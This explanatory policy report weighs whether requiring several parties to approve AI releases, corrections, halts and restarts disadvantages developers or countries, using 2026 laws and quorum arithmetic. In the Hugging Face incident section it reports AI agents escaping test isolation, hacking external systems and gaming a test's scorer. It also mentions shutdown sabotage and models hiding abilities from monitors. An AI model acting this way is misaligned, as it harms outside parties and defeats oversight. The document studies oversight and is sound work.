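# Does requiring several parties to approve AI deployment and correction put a developer or country at a competitive disadvantage?

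## What is multi-party approval of AI, and whose competitive position is at stake?

Multi-party approval of AI is a rule that several independent parties must agree before anyone releases, changes, halts or restarts an advanced AI system. Suppose a developer's chatbot is already on sale when its engineers discover that the right prompt will get the model to help a user break into a hospital's network. They have a patch ready the same afternoon, but they cannot ship it until a government agency, an outside evaluator (a firm that tests models it did not build) and the developer's own board all agree. Until then, the faulty model either keeps running or goes offline, while competitors continue to sell theirs.

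Each of those three is a keyholder, a party whose agreement the rule requires. Deployment means making a model available for use by the developer's own staff or the public. Correction means retraining, patching, restricting or withdrawing a model that behaves wrongly. A halt is an order to stop running or training a model. The approval delay is the time between the developer being ready to act and the last keyholder agreeing. Much of the dispute about competition is over how long this delay lasts.

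A quorum rule sets how many keyholders must agree. Under "k of n", any k of the n keyholders are enough, so n − k + 1 refusals block a change. If the patch needs approval from all three parties (3 of 3), one refusal blocks it. If it needs 2 of 3, blocking it takes two refusals. For a given number of keyholders, a higher quorum lets through fewer dangerous changes but blocks more good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous change and a 10% chance of refusing a good one. Requiring 3 of 3 would then let through 0.1% of dangerous changes (0.1³) but block about 27% of good ones (1 − 0.9³). Under 2 of 3, both error rates would be about 2.8%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, and keyholders who all read the same test report will tend to make the same mistake.

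The quorum can also differ by action. A designer might let any one keyholder order a halt but require all three to approve a restart, because stopping too early usually does less harm than starting too soon. Corrections are hard to fit into this scheme. Delaying an urgent security patch is dangerous, as it is with a halt, but a "patch" can also be a substantially new model that nobody outside the company has tested.

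People want several parties to approve AI because they don't trust any one party to decide alone. A developer that approves its own models has a financial stake in the decision. A government that approves alone gains power over the companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, which may start out benign and end as limits on speech. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly give one political party's national committee, but not the other's, early access to the newest models before an election. If several parties must approve, an abuser needs accomplices, and a dangerous model gets out only if several parties fail to stop it. However, a good model also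 needs approval from all of them.

### Who holds the keys late in 2026

Governments have so far mostly created or proposed controls held by a single party. In the United States the main instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under section 3, agencies build a classified test of AI models' capabilities in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. This period ends when the partners get the model, not at public release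 as some accounts say, so the public may wait longer.

On paper, all of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The details are in a framework that officials completed in August. The White House had still not published it on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models covered among the things outsiders did not know. The White House has put no single agency in charge. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary lead the work jointly, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Whether all three must be satisfied before a model is released is not public, so it is unclear whether the government counts as one approving party or three.

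In practice, the government has gone further than the text. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, opened its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly describes a de facto preapproval regime. The GPT-5.6 launch supports this reading. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the restriction as "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability. If that reading is right, releasing a leading American model already requires approval from both the developer and the administration, and the public cannot read the rules the administration applies.

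Congress is considering a narrower measure, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which covers halts and would not require anyone's approval before a release. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported, and Lieu wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress sits in January.

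The details here come from the sponsor's draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before the bill was introduced. The bill would apply to a company that offers outsiders a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at market prices, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model, cut off its users or shut it down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. The term covers sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

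After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but they would have no vote. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary of Homeland Security did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically, and the company could then turn to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The draft has no separate procedure for approving a restart, which is a strange omission because a company may be waiting to bring back a repaired model.

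The European Union has gone furthest in law. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments to reduce systemic risk that the provider offers there. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, but they only advise the Commission, which makes the decision.

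These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised recalls in public over specific incidents, and the maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

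None of the three, as published, makes a release or a correction wait for several independent parties to agree. In each, one official or body decides after consulting others, who can object but cannot stop the decision. Under a quorum rule, their refusal would count. Inside companies, too, one party can usually order a halt alone. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to verify an automated alert about a misbehaving agent, and that it ultimately wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. No outside party takes part in that decision. Because full multi-party approval has barely existed, claims about its effect on competitiveness have to rely on reasoning and related cases.

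### Release, internal use and training

The effect of a delay on a developer's competitive position depends heavily on which activity has to wait. If only public release needs approval, the developer loses sales, users and what it would have learned from them during the wait, but its research continues. During a 30-day review under the executive order, the text doesn't bar the company from using the model in-house or training its successor, and it may well have a better model by the time the review ends. The developer can therefore lose some of its market lead without losing its lead in capability. A very long delay would eventually slow research too, because revenue helps pay for computing power.

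A rule on internal use affects a developer sooner. If engineers rely on their newest model to write code and plan experiments for the next one, withholding it slows the research itself. Requiring approval for further training is stricter still, because a refusal stops the developer from moving ahead at all. This requirement can also apply to corrections, since some faults can be fixed only by retraining.

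The American measures focus on AI systems at or near release, which leaves a gap for systems still being tested internally. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The bill quite possibly would not have applied. European law may cover more of what happens before release. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases to the public can still fall under the AI Act.

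### Rivals at home, abroad and in the open

"Competitive disadvantage" also covers several contests that an approval rule affects differently. One is between developers in the same country, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If only one developer adopts the rule, only that developer is delayed. A national rule that binds all of them should, in principle, leave their order unchanged, though its details can still favor some developers. For example, a firm that knows the test can prepare for it, and Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the secret American framework by September while open-source developers were largely left out.

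A national rule can still put a country's developers at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, because Washington can make American laboratories wait but not Chinese ones. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a geopolitical intelligence firm, argued in June that limits on releasing and exporting American models threatened to slow innovation and give Chinese rivals the advantage both in developing competing models and in selling them abroad. The claim about sales follows fairly directly from a limit on release, but the claim about development also depends on lost sales or users slowing research. The European Commission's power applies to the European market whatever the developer's nationality, so it covers American and Chinese providers alike. European customers are the ones who go without a restricted model.

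A third contest is between closed developers, who keep their models on their own servers, and developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A halt would have little effect on open-weight models, since the publisher cannot recall copies on other people's machines. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the American review would exempt them. 高's account of the White House meeting with AI companies agrees that, for now, officials would not put open-weight models through the voluntary tests. The Kill Switch Act's definitions are similarly written for companies that earn large sums from a hosted service or something like it. The Secretary could widen those definitions, but would have to consider how developers make their weights available when doing so. This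 contest overlaps with the other two, because an open-weight publisher may be a domestic or a foreign competitor.

Concern about competitiveness has already changed policy once. Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but pulled back over concern that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter of the Kill Switch Act predicts that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win customers their competitors cannot. That is plausible as a claim about the ability to shut agents down, but it does not address the disadvantage of needing three approvals before proceeding.

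The objection is that a developer or country that must wait for several parties to approve will release, correct and improve its systems later than a rival that needs no one's permission. If the delays add up to more than its lead, the rival will overtake it, and the most capable AI will belong to a developer or country that refused the rule.

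## How much time do several approvals add?

The delay depends mostly on whether the keyholders review at the same time or one after another, and on how many of them must approve. If five keyholders each need ten days on average and review one after another, the developer waits 50 days on average. If they all start together, the average wait is about 23 days when all five must approve and about 8 days when any three are enough.

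### Where these numbers come from

The 50 days is the sum of the review times. If n keyholders review in sequence and their average review time is m days, the total is nm days, however much their individual times vary.

Parallel reviews end when the slowest keyholder agrees, so the total time depends on how much review times vary. The simplest assumption is that they follow an exponential distribution, which means a keyholder's chance of agreeing in the next day is the same however long it has had the file. With an average of ten days, about 63% of reviews finish within ten days and about 5% take more than thirty.

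Now start all five together. Agreements arrive five times as fast as they would from one keyholder, so the first comes after 10/5 = 2 days on average. Four keyholders remain. Under the exponential assumption the time they have already spent brings them no closer to finishing, so the next agreement takes another 10/4 = 2.5 days. The remaining three take 3.3, 5 and 10 days, and the total is 22.8. In general, the last of n agreements arrives after

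m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

Waiting for the last keyholder takes 10 of the 23 days. When keyholders work in parallel, each extra one adds less time than the one before, and ten take about 29 days, compared with 100 in sequence.

A quorum rule cuts the wait by stopping before the slowest keyholders answer. Under k of n, the average wait is

m(1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

If three of five keyholders must approve, the wait is 2 + 2.5 + 3.3 = 7.8 days. This is less than the ten days a single keyholder would take, because the developer waits only for the three fastest.

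### Refusals

Keyholders can also refuse requests. If each of five keyholders independently refuses 5% of requests, all five approve about 77% of them (0.95⁵), so requiring unanimity blocks about 23%. With ten keyholders, it would block about 40%. If only three of the five must approve, it takes three refusals to block a request, which happens about once in 860 requests.

Some of those refusals will be justified, but even a justified refusal adds time if the developer repairs the model and applies again. Suppose every attempt goes to all five keyholders and has the same 77% chance of approval. The developer then needs 1/0.77 = 1.3 attempts on average. If each round runs until the last keyholder answers, the wait for parallel review grows from 23 days to about 30, plus the time for repairs.

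| Rule | Average wait if nobody refuses | Requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10 days | 5% |
| Any 3 of 5, in parallel | 7.8 days | 0.1% |
| Any 4 of 5, in parallel | 12.8 days | 2.3% |
| All 5, in parallel | 22.8 days | 23% |
| All 5, in sequence | 50 days | 23% |

The blocking figures again assume that the keyholders decide independently. If each of the five refuses 5% of requests, requiring unanimity blocks between 5% of requests, when they all refuse the same ones, and 25%, when no two refuse the same one. The 23% figure is therefore already close to the worst case, and shared information will usually lower it by making the keyholders' decisions more alike.

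However, shared information can also change the 5% refusal rate. After an alarming test result, every keyholder may become more cautious at once. If each then refuses 20% of requests, still independently, a unanimity rule blocks 67% of all requests.

Politics can also raise or lower the share of requests that are blocked. Suppose three of the five keyholders are agencies under the same president and always vote together. A unanimity rule then blocks about 14% of requests, because there are only three independent decisions. But a 3-of-5 rule blocks 5% instead of 0.1%, because the president's agencies can block a request by themselves. If keyholders come from opposing camps and object to different things, the share blocked under unanimity rises back towards 25%, or past it if hostility makes each of them refuse more often.

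### What the formula leaves out

An exponential distribution makes very short reviews the most common, which is wrong for AI testing because somebody has to set up the tests, run them and read the results. Suppose instead that each review takes seven days plus a random extra time averaging three days. The mean is still ten days, but five reviews in parallel now take 14 days on average instead of 23, while five in sequence still take 50. The formula therefore overstates the parallel delay when reviews take similar amounts of time.

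Long tails have the opposite effect. If a keyholder answers in 5 days nineteen times out of twenty, and in 105 days the other time, perhaps because its one expert is on leave or a legal dispute has delayed the file, the mean is again ten days. All five will have agreed by day 5 in 77% of cases, but in the other 23% the developer waits 105 days. The average wait is about 28 days, which is far from either outcome. A developer planning a launch probably cares more about the risk of a 105-day wait.

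The formula also assumes that a complete file is ready on the first day, but outside testers often start with much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that developers give testers inconsistent access and limited technical information, some of which the testers cannot verify. The developer's staff also need time to arrange secure access. Five parallel reviews may need the same few engineers, in which case parts of them would have to run one after another.

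Rounds of questions also add time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators eventually decide whether risky models may be released, and that they be able to ask for more tests, safeguards or training. It does not estimate the extra time, but further training produces a different model, which a keyholder who approved the old version may want to review. This is especially slow when keyholders approve in sequence, because an objection from the fifth can reopen the four earlier approvals.

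### How long outside testers have had

No developer has yet asked five independent keyholders to approve a release, so the closest measurements are of how long outside testers have had access to unreleased models. miclchen collected the published figures up to April 2026, partly with the help of an AI model, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The testers include METR, a nonprofit that studies how well models act on their own; the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI); and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

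| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
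| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The middle value is eight days, so the ten days in the worked example are about right for recent testing practice. Developers' own tests take a similar time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives a range of a few days to a couple of weeks for testing whether a model close to a danger threshold has the specific skills that an attacker lacks, and longer if the first results need following up.

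GPT-5 is the best case to compare with the 23 days. METR received its first version on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model 28 days later, on 7 August. Microsoft's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, also spent several weeks on it, though Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and so was hardly independent. On average, five parallel reviews would fit within 28 days, while five in sequence would take nearly twice that. The testers saw several versions, which suggests that OpenAI was still working on the model for part of the 28 days, so not all of that time was delay.

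These figures probably understate how long a real approval would take. The testers had no veto and developers decided when to launch, so the table shows how long developers were willing to wait more than how long testers needed. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time, and Anthropic released the model without one. If Apollo had been one of five keyholders under a unanimity rule, Anthropic would have had to wait for those experiments.

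The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Testers had pre-release access for that long to only one model in the table, GPT-5, and METR's active work took three of the four weeks. If each of five keyholders took exactly 20 business days, parallel reviews would add 28 calendar days and sequential reviews would add 140. With a minimum this long, whether reviews run in parallel or in sequence matters more than the number of keyholders.

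The American government's review times are harder to find. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports agreements that allow the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, to evaluate models before public release. CAISI earlier had one week to evaluate each of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. There are no public figures for the newer voluntary framework, and the administration has declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

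### Deadlines and silence

The most direct way to shorten a review is to set a time limit. The American limit of 30 days was the result of bargaining. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, the draft that Trump rejected in May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials pushed for 14. A proposal in Lawfare for a short government test before general release suggests two or three weeks.

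In the worked example, five keyholders working in parallel, averaging ten days each, would all finish within 14 days only 24% of the time, within 30 days 77% of the time, and within 90 days almost always. A 30-day limit lowers the average wait only from 23 days to about 20, so it mainly prevents very long waits. A 14-day limit lowers the average to 13 days, but at least one keyholder runs out of time in three cases out of four.

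A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when it passes. Under approval by default, a keyholder that has not responded by the deadline is treated as having approved. The developer can then set a launch date, and a keyholder cannot delay a model just by being slow, whether on purpose or for lack of staff. The White House order comes close to this on paper, since a developer needs no permit once the 30 days are over. The drawback is that an overworked keyholder in effect approves models it has not finished testing. Hard cases are also the most likely to run past the deadline, so the models that escape full review will tend to be the worrying ones.

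Refusal by default avoids this but lets an approver block a request by being slow. The draft AI Kill Switch Act applies refusal by default to requests to reconsider a shutdown. In the worked example, a 30-day limit with refusal by default would block 23% of release requests solely because the approvals were late. A compromise is to stop the clock while the developer answers questions. This prevents a developer from sending an incomplete file and waiting for the deadline, but it also restores much of the uncertainty the deadline was supposed to remove.

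More time lets evaluators repeat and debug their tests, which Charnock and colleagues point out reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. A tight deadline could therefore cause more mistaken refusals, and every refusal adds another round.

### Starting earlier

A review can also begin before the developer is ready to release. If a four-week review starts three weeks before the model is finished, it adds only one week. For example, outside testers began working on successive versions of GPT-4o in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch on 13 May, and continued until late June. This was before the period covered in the table.

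Under the Code of Practice, developers already run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as a given amount of training computation. If keyholders saw those results as they came in, they could object while the training could still be changed. But they would be less certain about what they were approving, because a model's abilities can change considerably in the last stages of training. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a benchmark may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how it behaves. Keyholders would therefore still need to check the finished model, and an early review helps only if that final check is much shorter than a full one.

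A related option is to vary the review with the risk. Under the Code, a developer may skip outside evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to one that has already passed. The developer shows this partly with benchmark scores no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. Keyholders could likewise approve certain types of fix in advance. This saves a lot of time on routine updates but little on a leader's next big model, which is meant to score higher than everything before it and is the release where a lost month would matter most.

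Developers can also release a model on a limited basis while the review continues. The Frontier Model Forum describes deploying to trusted partners, or with low caps on use, during further testing. The developer gets some revenue and feedback during the wait, but keyholders must accept that some outsiders will use a model nobody has fully approved. A small trial reduces the danger from ordinary misuse, but it protects less against a model that acts on its own or theft of its weights.

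### Evaluators inside the company

Much of the time in an outside review can go to contracts, security arrangements and learning how the developer's systems work. Evaluators who already work on-site have done this before a new model is ready. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's and having them work continuously instead of visiting before a release. The evaluators could then follow a model as it develops and check whether earlier repairs still work.

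There have been two trials so far. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Being on site did not give them full access, since they could not query the model involved. The incident was also so large that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Neither visit was a review before a release, so they do not show how many days an embedded team would save.

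Embedded evaluators see more trade secrets and take up staff time. They may also come to share the company's view of what is urgent, which is a problem if their approval is supposed to be independent. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company and the evaluators agree on access and independence beforehand, and that the evaluators keep editorial control of their public reports. A regulator could also have embedded evaluators collect the evidence and keyholders outside the company decide. The keyholders would then all get the same file at the same time and could review it in parallel, but they would all lack any evidence the evaluators had missed.

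### Quorums in place of unanimity

Requiring approval from three of the five keyholders instead of all five saves more time than any of the deadlines above, and it also reduces delays from rare, very slow reviews. In the earlier example, where one review in twenty took 105 days, three keyholders would almost always have agreed by day 5.

A 3 of 5 rule saves time by not waiting for the two slowest keyholders, who may be slow because they have found a problem. It also treats keyholders as interchangeable. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, while METR works mainly on autonomy. If the five keyholders were specialists like these, three of them could approve a model's release even if the biology reviewer had refused or had not finished.

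One remedy is to require approval from one particular keyholder and any two of the other four. In the worked example, this raises the average wait from 8 days to about 12, which is still roughly half the wait under unanimity. But the compulsory keyholder can now block a release alone, so at least 5% of requests fail, and one reviewer's long delays can again hold up the developer. A designer could give the compulsory role to whichever specialist covers the model's most dangerous ability, though the keyholders would have to agree on which ability that is before the review period starts.

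## What does it cost when corrections, and not only releases, must wait?

A late release costs the developer sales, but a late correction also affects the people already using the faulty model. Until the required parties approve the repair, the developer must either leave the fault in place or switch off something its customers rely on.

Each day a patch waits for approval, the fault does more harm if the model stays on, and the outage costs more if it is switched off. Suppose the fault does $1 million of harm a day and an outage costs $3 million a day. If all five keyholders must approve the patch, which took about 23 days in the earlier worked example, the wait costs about $23 million with the model on and $69 million with it off. If any three of the five can approve it, which took about eight days, the wait costs about $8 million or $24 million. Under either rule, it is cheaper to keep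 the model on while waiting. If the fault did $10 million of harm a day, an outage would be cheaper, and the developer should switch the model off. Disabling one function or capping use may cost less than either option.

The developer loses revenue during an outage, but much of the harm from a fault falls on outsiders, such as a hospital whose network someone attacks with a chatbot's help. A developer deciding alone will therefore tend to keep a faulty model running too long, especially if its customers can switch to a rival the same day. This is a good reason to let outsiders order a halt, but a weak one for making the developer wait for approval to install a repair.

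### One keyholder to stop, several to restart

Under the asymmetric rule mentioned earlier, one keyholder could order a halt but several would have to approve a restart, so outsiders could halt a system quickly. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar rule for decisions inside OpenAI. Four groups would all have to approve a risky deployment, or continued development past a checkpoint, and each would have a "big red button" for emergencies. The essay contrasts this with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against flying but had no veto.

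Letting any one keyholder halt the model has a drawback, since each additional keyholder is another source of false alarms. If each of five keyholders mistakenly halts the model once every five years on average, the developer can expect one mistaken halt a year. If a restart then takes 18 days, a figure taken from a real case, the model is off for an average of about 5% of the year. If the mistakes come at random, about 37% of years have none and 26% have two or more.

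The restart rule changes the bill considerably. Here are the annual costs of one mistaken halt, using the approval times from the earlier example:

| Restart requires | Days off | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5, in parallel | 7.8 | 2.1% |
| The 18-day case | 18 | 4.9% |
| All 5, in parallel | 22.8 | 6.2% |
| All 5, in sequence | 50 | 13.7% |

Ten keyholders with the same error rate would double the number of mistaken halts. A developer that lost 5% of its operating days could lose well over 5% of its business. Companies that build on cloud services often expect them to work 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. An 18-day outage would lead many of them to sign up with a second supplier, and some would stay with that supplier.

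Requiring two keyholders to agree on a halt would nearly eliminate mistaken halts. If their errors are independent, two of the five would make a mistake in the same week only about once in 65 years. But the rule would also fail to stop real dangers more often. Suppose each keyholder has a 60% chance of noticing a given danger. At least one of the five would notice it 99% of the time, and at least two would notice it 91% of the time. For a fault that could do catastrophic damage, those eight percentage points are probably worth more than the lost sales.

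A better compromise may be a halt that expires. One keyholder could stop the model for three days, and a second would have to agree to extend the halt. One mistaken halt a year would then stop the model for 0.8% of the year instead of 5%. But if a lone keyholder is right and can't persuade a second within three days, the dangerous model comes back on. Under the draft AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a halt would not lapse if officials stayed silent.

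Slow restarts also make people reluctant to stop a system in the first place. Suppose a real fault would do $100 million of damage before anybody else caught it, and an outage costs $1 million a day. If a mistaken halt lasts one day, halting is worthwhile once the chance of a real fault exceeds about 1%. If it lasts 18 days, the chance has to exceed about 15%. A rule meant to make restarts careful can therefore discourage people from acting on early warnings.

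### Response times in the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case for studying response times. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability in environments the company had meant to isolate. They got onto the internet through a server that supplied software packages and looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

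| Date | Agents' activity | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | They exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed; the runs continued |
| 27 June | They scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that no stop was necessary |
| 5 July | They had taken administrator control of the package server | Staff took the server offline and began repairs |
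| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8 July | They reached the internet by a new route | None |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Staff linked the activity to Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |
| 23–25 July | | The company shut down the model family, then stopped all training and use of the main model |

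It took time to notice and understand the agents' behavior, but no approval rule slowed the response. Eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to a halt, and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion three days before that alert. The shutdown was not complete until at least 29 July, ten days after the alert, when OpenAI found and stopped one more version of the model.

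The agents moved much faster. METR and Redwood Research found that they developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents in separate environments took part between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI says that inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. If a committee had received the first report in the evening and met the next morning, the break-in would have been much larger by then.

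OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August, in which one AI system reads another's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Suppose five keyholders had received that warning and each took a day on average to decide on a halt, with decision times spread as in the earlier example. At least one would have decided within a day 99% of the time, and at least two 94% of the time. All five would have done so only 10% of the time, so requiring unanimity for a halt would have wasted most of the warning. Monitoring may give less warning of future incidents, because OpenAI improved its monitor for the investigation using hindsight about this one.

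The restart on 7 July is at least as instructive as the late halt. Staff found a serious compromise, rebuilt the server overnight and resumed the tests within two days. The agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, says more harshly that the team decided not to interfere, halt work or tell anyone further up. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

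If several groups had needed to approve the restart, the team with the missing information might have been one of them. This is the incident's strongest support for multi-party approval, but it depends on the groups knowing different things. Five managers reading the same security ticket would probably have approved the restart too. Waiting would also have done little commercial harm, since an 18-day delay on 7 July would have held up an internal hacking test while OpenAI's products stayed on sale.

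### A 35-second switch and a 30-minute decision

OpenAI has since made the mechanical part of a halt very fast. Its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out safeguards from training to public release, including a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI says in *Control Room* that the system connects every research workload that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

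A monitor, itself an AI model, sends Control Room the identity of a job that should stop. The next time the job requests the model, the software that serves the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains, and OpenAI hopes to remove it. If Control Room breaks down or is tampered with, the software refuses all requests until service returns. That is a sensible default, but it adds another way for jobs to be halted by mistake. Control Room covers research, while OpenAI's public products have separate shutdown arrangements.

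A switch has to be reliable as well as fast. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room. It got out through a gap in the network's filtering, and the automatic stop failed.

When the switch does work, nearly all the remaining time is spent on people deciding. The 35 seconds are only about 2% of the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to check a severe alert. If five outside keyholders had to agree to the pause and each took an hour on average, which would be remarkably quick for people in five organizations, getting all five to agree would take 2.3 hours. Outsiders can do more good by agreeing beforehand on the behavior that triggers an automatic stop and by having their own stop button, though the button would be of little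 use unless they could also see the alerts.

A committee has more room to take part in the decision to restart a training run. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A month later, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. Outside keyholders could review the same documents, though at current testing speeds this would add days or weeks.

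### Approving corrections in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that run on software. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its application. For devices that use AI, FDA guidance says the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again if it follows the protocol. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

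For example, a company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could let the company release any new version that still detects an agreed share of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans.

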